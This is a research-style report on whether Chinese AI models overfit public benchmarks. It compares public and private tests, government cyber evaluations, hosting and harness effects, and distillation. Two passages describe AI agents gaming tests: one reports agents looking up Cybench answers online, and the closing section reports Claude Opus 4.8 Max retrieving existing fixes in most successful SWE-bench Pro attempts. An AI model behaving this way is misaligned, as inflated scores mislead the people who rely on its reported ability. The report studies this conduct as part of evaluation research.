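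METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR has measured only a handful of Chinese models. As of spring 2026, the latest was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. Its time horizon was a little under an hour, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is more than eight months older. At an 80% success rate, K2 Thinking's horizon was only 15 minutes.

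Moonshot had presented K2 Thinking as a rival to GPT-5, with higher scores on some public benchmarks. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at more than two hours. Part of this difference could come from the length of the tasks, as with DeepSWE. One model is also not enough to establish a pattern, and METR's figures do not cover the 2026 Chinese models that did well on DeepSWE and ARC-AGI-2.

### Professional tasks in late 2026

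Kimi K3 did as well on one private test of office work as expected from its public standing. The test, AA-Briefcase, consists of long assignments that Artificial Analysis does not publish. K3 came second on it and third on the company's overall index, where it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If K3's index score had come largely from overfitting, its rank should have fallen on the private test.

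Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, has published results for a wider range of professional work. The table compares Kimi K3 with GPT-5.6 Sol, released a week earlier, and gives the best listed model from each country. Surge AI does not list every model on every test.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Chinese model | Best US model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 5.5% | 11.8% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 17.0% | Claude Opus 5.5, 42.5% |
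| Healthcare | 4.0% | 4.4% | Hy4 Preview, 6.4% | Claude Opus 5.5, 48.3% |
| Tax | 0% | – | Hy4 Preview, 1.6% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.8% |
| Software engineering judgment | 12.2% | – | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max, 16.7% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50.6% |
| Spreadsheets | 13.4% | – | GLM 5.3, 21.4% | Gemini 4 Argon, 38.3% |
| Everyday requests (rating) | 1077 | 1027 | Kimi K3, 1077 | Claude Fable 5, 1099 |
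| Writing (rating) | 1069 | 1057 | Kimi K3, 1069 | Claude Fable 5, 1110 |

K3's success rate was half of GPT-5.6 Sol's in finance and about the same in healthcare. K3 had a higher rating for everyday requests, and its lead in writing was within the margins of error. K3 ranked below GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, so it did not do consistently worse on these tests than its public ranking suggests.

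The best US scores are far higher, especially in healthcare, but they come mostly from newer models. Surge AI's finance results show how quickly scores are rising. Claude Fable 5, from June, scored 18.3%. Kimi K3.1 Pro came close in October with 17.0%, a lag of at least four and a half months. By then, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 42.5%.

Some US models do no better than the Chinese ones. On the software engineering test, Gemini 4 Argon scored 16.1%, slightly below K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. On spreadsheets, GLM 5.3 was within two points of both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's models account for most of the US lead, so the choice of US model changes D more than it did on ARC-AGI-2.

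These results are weaker evidence than results from a test documented to be private. Surge AI does not state on its leaderboards whether all the tasks are unpublished. It also sells training data, and may have sold customers material in the same style as its tests. If it did, and those customers are mainly US companies, their models would have an advantage over Chinese models on these tasks.

### A security test that a Chinese model won

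A private test from April 2026 shows that Chinese models don't always do worse when the questions are secret. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) describes ten scenarios in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. Lebovic's team had discovered the weaknesses itself and had not made them public. One of them allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a large US bank.

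GLM-5.1 did better on these scenarios than Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months older, as it had on many public benchmarks. Its lead was therefore not limited to questions that Z.ai could have seen. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better than GLM-5.1. However, Opus 4.6 had beaten GLM-5.1 on DeepSWE, so which of the two does better depends on the kind of work.

Ten scenarios are a small sample, and success in them depends on whether a model attempts the attack as well as on its skill. A US model with stricter safety training might refuse an attack that a Chinese model would attempt.

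The largest Qwen 3.5 model did very badly on the same test despite good public scores, which is the pattern overfitting would produce. Its successor, Qwen 3.6 Plus, did better than Opus 4.6. Lebovic concludes that Chinese models were worse at such tasks a few months earlier but are no longer consistently worse.

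## US and UK government evaluations

The US and UK governments test Chinese models partly with their own benchmarks. In the United States, CAISI has published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai since September 2025. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how well models can attack computer systems. CAISI's study of DeepSeek V4 Pro bears most directly on overfitting because it compared Chinese and US models on a public and a private programming test, using the same agent software. These results are enough to calculate a differential drop.

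### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K2 Thinking

In its first evaluation, CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST, September 2025) reports that the best US model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks.

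In December 2025, CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek's V3.1. The table gives percentage scores on seven of the eight benchmarks in that comparison.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 26.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
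| Cybench (cyber) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.6 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 75.0 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 84.3 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

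V3.1 matched Anthropic's Opus 4 on GPQA and beat it in mathematics, but scored 12 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified and 30 points lower on CVE-Bench. K2 Thinking scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on SMT 2025 but solved little more than half as many tasks on Cybench.

These scores are better evidence that Chinese models were weaker at long tasks that require tools than that they overfit exam-style tests. SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench are public too, so DeepSeek and Moonshot could have prepared for them as easily as for GPQA. Some US models were also weak at these tasks. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, trailed DeepSeek V3.1 by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified.

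Agents can also raise their scores on these public tests by looking up answers while taking them. CAISI found that agents had solved some Cybench challenges with answers or walkthroughs from the internet. In some SWE-Bench Verified runs, CAISI gave agents internet access to install software, which they could also use to reach newer versions of the code with the problem already fixed.

### Nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro

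CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. It committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not select the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI describes only two of them as held-out and uncontaminated: the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
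|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
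| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Estimated capability | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond is partly an estimate, because CAISI extrapolated it from a subset of the challenges. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score, and CAISI mentions technical problems with that run.

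To avoid handicapping V4 Pro, CAISI hosted it on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and maximum reasoning, and controlled the agent software and token budgets across models. CAISI also reproduced the GPQA Diamond score that DeepSeek reported, which makes a basic error in the set-up unlikely.

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2, the two held-out tests, but scored within 5 points of it on six of the seven tests that CAISI classes as public. This pattern is consistent with overfitting, but V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on the seventh public test, CTF-Archive-Diamond. In log-odds, the gaps are 0.65 on PortBench, 0.69 on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.59 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. Since the gap on a public test is about as large, the gaps on the held-out tests may not be due to those tests being private. V4 Pro scored below 50% on all three, so it may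 simply fall behind on harder tasks.

### The item response model and the eight-month lag

CAISI combines the nine scores with item response theory, the exam-scoring model behind the use of log-odds. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI estimates both by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A task that few models solve gets a high δ. Because each task has its own difficulty value, the method can compare models tested on different benchmarks, including older models that CAISI never ran on the newest ones.

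CAISI chose the one-parameter version of the theory, in which tasks differ only in difficulty, because it was simple and predicted results well. This version has no term for how familiar a model is with a task. If V4 Pro had memorized answers to public tests, the extra correct answers would raise its estimated ability, θ. Seven of V4 Pro's nine benchmarks are public, so overfitting by Chinese models could make even CAISI's estimate of their lag too short.

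CAISI reports θ on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6, which is 199 points higher, would be expected to succeed 76% of the time, and GPT-5.5, which is 460 points higher, 93% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini is 51 points below V4 Pro, a difference within the margins of error.

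The eight-month lag is based on V4 Pro matching GPT-5 on this scale. The trend lines through the two countries' frontier models are also about eight months apart.

CAISI's own earlier results cast some doubt on whether V4 Pro is only level with GPT-5. The V4 Pro study gives no benchmark scores for GPT-5, but four of its public benchmarks also appear in the 2025 comparison. V4 Pro beat GPT-5 on all four, by 11 points on SWE-Bench Verified, 3 on GPQA, 5 on OTIS-AIME and 4 on SMT. On ARC-AGI-2, it was also far ahead of Grok 4, which came out the month before GPT-5. If the two models are level overall, GPT-5 presumably did better on other tests, most likely in cybersecurity or on PortBench. CAISI may also have changed its settings between the studies, which would make the older scores a poor basis for comparison. Either way, an evaluator who gave those other tests less weight could place V4 Pro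 ahead of GPT-5 and estimate a shorter lag.

The five domains do not influence the estimate equally, even though CAISI gives them equal weight. In a one-parameter model, the information a task provides about an AI model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the AI model's chance of success. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.03 when p is 97%. V4 Pro's good results in mathematics therefore affect the estimate less than its poor results on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test.

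### From SWE-Bench Verified to PortBench

D can be calculated directly from the two software benchmarks. In SWE-Bench Verified, an agent fixes reported problems in 12 popular software projects. CAISI uses 489 of these public tasks. In PortBench, an agent rewrites a working program in another programming language. The agent's score is the percentage of hidden test cases the new program passes.

For V4 Pro, the odds of success fall from 74:26 to 44:56, or from 2.85 to 0.79. The natural logarithms of these odds are 1.05 and −0.24, so the log-odds fall by 1.29. The table gives the same calculation for the other models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, is the source of the figures for Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a limited release.

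| Model | Country | SWE-Bench Verified | PortBench | Drop in points | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | US | 89.6% | 80.1% | 9.5 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 87.1% | 60.7% | 26.4 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 81% | 78% | 3 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 79% | 60% | 19 | 0.92 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75.3% | 41.7% | 33.6 | 1.45 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74% | 44% | 30 | 1.29 |
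| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73% | 41% | 32 | 1.36 |

In log-odds, D for V4 Pro is 1.10 against GPT-5.5, 0.37 against Opus 4.6 and −0.07 against GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro lost more than the best US models, but no more than GPT-5.4 mini, which had almost the same public score. If overfitting were specific to Chinese developers, V4 Pro should have scored well below GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench, but it scored 3 points higher.

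GPT-5.4 mini is a useful comparison because CAISI chose it to compare costs, not to test for overfitting. CAISI ruled out US models that did much worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

Comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 gives a similar result at higher scores. Opus 4.8 dropped 26 points from the public test to the private one and GLM-5.2 dropped 34, but Opus 4.8 started closer to 100%, and the two drops are almost the same in log-odds. Opus 4.8 also scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public test but less than 1 point higher on the private one. This is consistent with overfitting by a US developer, although Anthropic may instead have improved the model's ability to repair code but not to translate it.

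The smaller differences could be real or due to sampling error. The standard errors in CAISI's July report are about 2 points for SWE-Bench Verified and 3 to 5 for PortBench. If the errors are independent, D between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 has a standard error of about 0.3 in log-odds, so the observed D of 1.10 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The D of 0.37 between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 has a much smaller drop than any other model in the table, from either country.

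#### Why this pair of tests cannot settle the matter

The tests differ in task and token budget as well as secrecy. Rewriting a whole program is harder for most models than fixing a reported problem in an existing one, and that alone can lower a weak model's score more than a strong one's. CAISI also allowed twice as many tokens on PortBench, but a model that uses tokens inefficiently may gain little from the increase.

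The match with GPT-5.4 mini could also hide overfitting. V4 Pro might have lost ground because it had trained on SWE-Bench Verified, while GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.4, lost the same amount because small models struggle with long tasks. D would then be near zero even though V4 Pro's public score was inflated.

PortBench gives partial credit, so V4 Pro's score of 44% means that its programs passed an average of 44% of the hidden test cases, not that it completed 44% of the tasks. Log-odds calculated from such scores are convenient for comparison, but they are not the log-odds of success used in the item response model.

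CAISI could tell these explanations apart by testing models on a private set of repairs in the style of SWE-Bench Verified, or on a public set of PortBench tasks. Either test would keep the type of work the same and change only whether developers could have seen the tasks.

### GLM-5.2 and a changed suite

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its programming ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for programming, but found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, implying a lag of about six months.

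That looks like an improvement on V4 Pro's eight months, but the two models scored almost the same outside cybersecurity. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a cybersecurity benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, compared with V4 Pro's estimated 32%. On the seven other benchmarks run on both models, their scores differed by about 2 points or less, and V4 Pro was ahead on PortBench.

CAISI had also changed its suite. For the July estimate, which used 15 benchmarks, it dropped ARC-AGI-2 and the abstract reasoning domain and added ExploitBench, a public cyber test. These changes may explain part of the difference between six months and eight. They also left PortBench as the only private test of capability, so the July estimate depends even more on public benchmarks than the May one did.

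### Near-parity in mathematics

Chinese models are nearly level with US models on all of CAISI's mathematics tests. V4 Pro scored 96% to 97% on the three sets, ahead of Opus 4.6 on each and no more than 3 points behind GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6%, and beat both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 on SMT 2025.

All three sets are public and consist of high-school contest problems, so the scores cannot show how much of this parity would hold on new problems. The sets are also nearly saturated, like AIME 2026. They contain 30, 55 and 58 problems, so a gap of 2 or 3 points amounts to one or two problems. CAISI has no private mathematics test that could reveal a difference.

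The mathematics results also depended on the prompt. CAISI used one supplied by Z.ai, which tells the model how to lay out its answer, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. With a standard prompt, near-parity would have looked like a Chinese deficit. Developers can recommend a prompt for a public benchmark, but they cannot work out the best one for a private test such as PortBench.

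### Kimi K3 and later cyber evaluations

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. In AISI's internal tests, the gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate is based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro.

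UK AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks from its own suite, with five attempts at each, and on a smaller number of long exercises in simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the main long exercise, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. UK AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models because it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

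Another agency, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, using a different set of benchmarks.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped Code Arena's web-design ranking on its release in July. A week later, it placed much lower in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%.

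This 44-point gap is not a differential drop. ExploitBench is public, so overfitting by Moonshot would have narrowed the gap. The agencies based their joint estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on this benchmark alone, because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run.

The gap also depends on which US models are compared. The 76.2% is an average for the most cyber-capable US models, which Shen notes are unnamed. In CAISI's run earlier that month, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, only 6 to 9 points above K3's score. The runs are not exactly comparable, since GLM-5.2's score rose by 3 points between them, but K3 was evidently much closer to US models from the spring than to the newest ones.

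K3 also completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in UK AISI's main simulated exercise, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models finished it in six and seven. The agencies ran the US models with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, so refusals are unlikely to have lowered the US scores much.

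K3 could be weak at cybersecurity without having overfitted any benchmark. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, whose safeguards block advanced cyber requests. K3 would then have learned much less about cybersecurity than about ordinary programming.

CAISI assessed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI ranked the model first among open-weight models in cyber ability. In early December, NIST's list of CAISI publications still had no evaluation of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

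On 8 December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro had matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot had announced K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, which put the model four to five months behind Mythos 5 on these new exercises. UK AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July. If K3.1 Pro's abilities had come mostly from familiar tests, it should have been further behind.

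Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. K3.1 Pro might have done better with different training, so cyber tests may understate its general ability, and a low score on one would not be a sign of overfitting.

### Criticism of CAISI's evaluations

CAISI is part of the US government, which wants US companies to win. When it published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The agency has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the agency's duties include helping "ensure U.S. dominance" of international AI standards. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI likely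 has its own political agenda, and notes that the gap between the countries widens over time in CAISI's data but stays roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index.

CAISI's political interest is a reason to check its results, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong. CAISI has published findings unfavorable to US companies, including the near-parity in mathematics and a comparison in which V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also produced the PortBench scores that weaken the case that overfitting is specific to Chinese models.

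The objection that outsiders cannot verify PortBench is harder to answer. In May, CAISI promised a detailed description, but its July report only briefly summarized the task and scoring. Outsiders cannot judge whether the hidden test cases are fair or whether the choice of programming languages favors some models. ARC-AGI-2 is easier to check because the ARC Prize Foundation also tests models on the same semi-private puzzles. The foundation's official score for Opus 4.6 is about 69%, compared with CAISI's 63%, and the two organizations average their results differently.

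The PortBench tasks were also held out less strictly from US models than from Chinese ones. CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so only the US developers could have seen the tasks. There is no sign that either company trained on them.

The choice of domains affects the lag even if every score is correct. Cybersecurity makes up a fifth of the weight in the V4 Pro study, which suits an agency responsible for national security risks but not someone who wants to know how well a model writes or does bookkeeping. Abstract reasoning makes up another fifth and is tested only by ARC-AGI-2. CAISI committed to the suite in advance, so it could not choose tests by their results, but the suite can still favor one side.

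Only two of the nine benchmarks that CAISI ran on V4 Pro are private. ARC-AGI-2 has 20% of the weight and PortBench has 10%, so public tests account for the other 70%. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with its own therefore doesn't separate public tests from private ones. One of its charts shows V4 Pro trailing on benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report, but these include CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public.

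CAISI's check against DeepSeek's GPQA score covers only some of the possible errors. GPQA uses multiple-choice questions that a model answers without tools. V4 Pro fell furthest behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench and the cyber test, where it had to work as an agent. Results on those tests also depend on the agent software and the token limit. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for these reasons. Running V4 Pro on PortBench with different agent software and a higher token limit would show how much of its 34-point gap to GPT-5.5 comes from the set-up.

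## Checking for causes other than overfitting

A Chinese model's score can drop more than a US model's on a private test even if neither model has overfitted. The evaluator may have run the Chinese model badly, or the test may include tasks that the model's developer did little to train it for. US models' public benchmark scores can also be inflated, which makes the differential drop D too small.

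### Hosts that serve open-weight models badly

The companies that host open-weight models use different software, hardware and limits. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 such companies on one Chinese measurement service in late 2025, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. Prices for the same model tended to be similar, but speed, input length limits and support for standard interfaces varied more. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct.

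Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* measured how much scores depend on the host by running several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and keeping everything else the same. Every model's score varied. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on the best hosts and below 40% on the worst, according to The Decoder. Some hosts rejected requests, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and some stopped the model before it reached the advertised token limit. In this test, Epoch AI marked a question wrong if the request still failed after up to three retries. It normally clears such errors before reporting results, so the spread overstates the harm to a careful evaluation. Cut-off answers are easier to miss than failed requests because they can look like ordinary mistakes.

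These failures can look like overfitting because evaluators often run private tests on outside hosts to keep the questions from the developer. Epoch AI also found that hosts serve newer models noticeably worse. A new Chinese model may therefore have a public score from its developer's own service and a private score from a host that is still fixing bugs. If a model would have scored 60% on the private test but the host spoils a tenth of its answers, the private score falls to 54% and D rises by 6 points.

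In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing hosted models with its own reference copies, which it runs from the official weights. On 250 hard academic questions, the most restrictive hosts of GLM-5.2 scored at most half as high as the reference copy because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. On a test of tool use, some hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the reference copy. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference copy. Bad hosting can therefore lower the scores of open-weight models from any country, by an amount that depends on the model.

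Moonshot had a similar problem with Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI says that wrong sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word, caused many of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. It also says that differences between outside hosts and its own service are widespread. Moonshot has an interest in blaming the hosts, but measurements by Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis make its account believable. METR uses outside hosts, so its estimate of a time horizon under an hour for K2 Thinking may be too low.

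An evaluator can check a host by running a public test on it and comparing the result with the developer's published score. CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, so major hosting errors are unlikely to explain the model's low score on PortBench. But neither test uses tools, so this check could miss faulty tool calls, which were one of the main problems with gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot's checks for hosts include tool calls and a full programming test.

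### Harnesses and token limits

The harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, can also favor one model over another. Epoch AI found that changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. If both models scored highest with the same harness and lowest with the same harness, switching between those two harnesses would change the gap between the models by 4 points.

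The interface through which the harness calls a model can matter even more. MiniMax reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service, differ by 23 points between its own interface and the standard one that most evaluators use. OpenAI reports that its newer interface raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%. The two figures come from different tests, but they show that using one interface for every model can still favor some models over others.

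Lambert and Brand (2025), in *Latest open artifacts (#15)*, blame a weak harness for DeepSeek V3.1's low SWE-bench Verified score in CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation. They note that this score was far lower than the one DeepSeek reported, while CAISI's MMLU-Pro and GPQA scores were close to DeepSeek's own. A weak harness could explain why DeepSeek seemed good at exams and poor at agent work. However, CAISI's SWE-bench scores tend to be low for other models too, and Lambert and Brand do not show that the harness hurt DeepSeek more than its US rivals. SWE-bench Verified is also a public test, so if a weak harness lowers a Chinese model's score there but not on a private test, D becomes smaller.

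Tight token limits could hold back Chinese models that need more text to reach an answer. To test for this in its cyber evaluation, UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on 70 short tasks, then 50 million on its full set of 96 tasks. The same US models came closest to GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro both times, so the token limit does not explain the lag of four to five months on those tasks.

### Comparing open-weight models with each other

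Most comparisons between Chinese and US models also compare open-weight models with closed ones. A closed model usually runs on its developer's own well-tested service, and a company that releases one model's weights may keep a stronger model private. If openness causes the larger drops, US open-weight models should have them too.

The best available comparison uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. In MathArena's runs, it had a similar AIME 2025 score to two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GLM 4.5. Its drop from AIME 2025 to CMIMC was about 12 points smaller than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's and 18 points smaller than GLM 4.5's. Openness cannot explain these differences, but chance might, because each difference has a standard error of up to 11 or 12 points.

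CAISI's 2025 results do not point to a weakness shared by all open-weight models either. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, in mathematics, science and software engineering, but gpt-oss led by 5.5 points on CVE-Bench and 9.5 on Cybench, both cyber benchmarks. This suggests that V3.1's poor cyber results had more to do with DeepSeek's training than with its open weights. The closed GPT-5.4 mini also lost as much as V4 Pro between SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench, so a large drop does not require open weights.

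One US model is too few to settle the question, and gpt-oss is now old. Lambert and Brand also report that its unusual number format and complex tool use caused problems at launch for the people running it, so early tests may have underrated it.

Newer US open-weight models would make better comparisons. Candidates include Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which DigitalOcean ranks first among them on public benchmarks, Amazon's Ergo, and Meta's 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, which is listed in Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*. An evaluator could choose one whose public score matches a Chinese model's and run both on the same servers, first on the original DeepSWE tasks and then on MaxxBench's altered versions. If both scores fell by about the same amount, neither the developers' countries nor differences in hosting would be needed to explain the drop.

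### Narrow training and learning from other models

A model may also do badly on a private test because its developer trained it thoroughly on common tasks but much less on the kinds in that test. This is not overfitting, because the model does just as well on new problems of familiar kinds. A developer with less computing power or less varied data would probably leave more of these gaps in training.

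Even a leading US company's models have had uneven skills. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for patterns in models' scores across many benchmarks. About half the variation came from a single general factor, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. A second, much weaker factor mostly separated Anthropic's models from the rest. At the time, Anthropic's models were strong at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as modest evidence that developers have to invest in each skill separately.

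Claude ranked lower on the mostly private FrontierMath than on a public agent benchmark. If Anthropic were a Chinese company, that drop would have looked like overfitting.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could create similar gaps. The new model learns to handle the kinds of requests the older model answered, but learns little about the kinds it refused or never received. The Decoder offered this as a reason for Kimi K3's low cyber scores. It also reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to improve K3.

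Missing answers about hacking can explain only part of K3's uneven results. K3 was also far behind on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2, and Claude has no reason to refuse mathematics problems or grid puzzles. Those gaps would need another cause, such as a choice by Moonshot to concentrate on programming and agents.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, interprets the same unevenness as a sign of tuning. Clark (2026) writes in *Import AI 465* that K3 has some brittleness "which smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'" and that open-weight models sometimes generalize less well than closed ones. He offers no test of his own, and Anthropic competes with Moonshot. He supports the broader claim with UK AISI's finding that open-weight models lag further behind on long simulated attacks than on short tasks. But UK AISI cannot tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they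 could not keep a long plan going, and neither would be overfitting.

An evaluator can distinguish overfitting from narrow training by testing a model first on new problems of the same kind and difficulty, then on a different kind of work. An overfitted model should score lower on the first test, while a narrowly trained one should score lower only on the second. Kimi K3's ARC-AGI-2 results fit narrow training better, since it did about as well on the semi-private puzzles as on the public ones but scored 25 points below GPT-5.5, which had a similar overall rating. The drops on MaxxBench are closer to what overfitting would produce, provided that the alterations did not make the tasks harder.

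### Inflated US scores

D also depends on how much US models gain on public tests by means other than solving the problems. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, measured one such gain on SWE-bench Pro. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an AI auditor's review of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. The auditor found that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out, usually from the web and less often from the project's stored history.

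Cursor then repeated the test in a stricter harness, which deleted the project's history and blocked internet access except for installing software. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one percentage point.

Opus 4.8 Max's score fell much less than the 63% figure might suggest. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score, but it lost only 14 points when it could no longer look them up, so it must have been able to solve most of those tasks without them.

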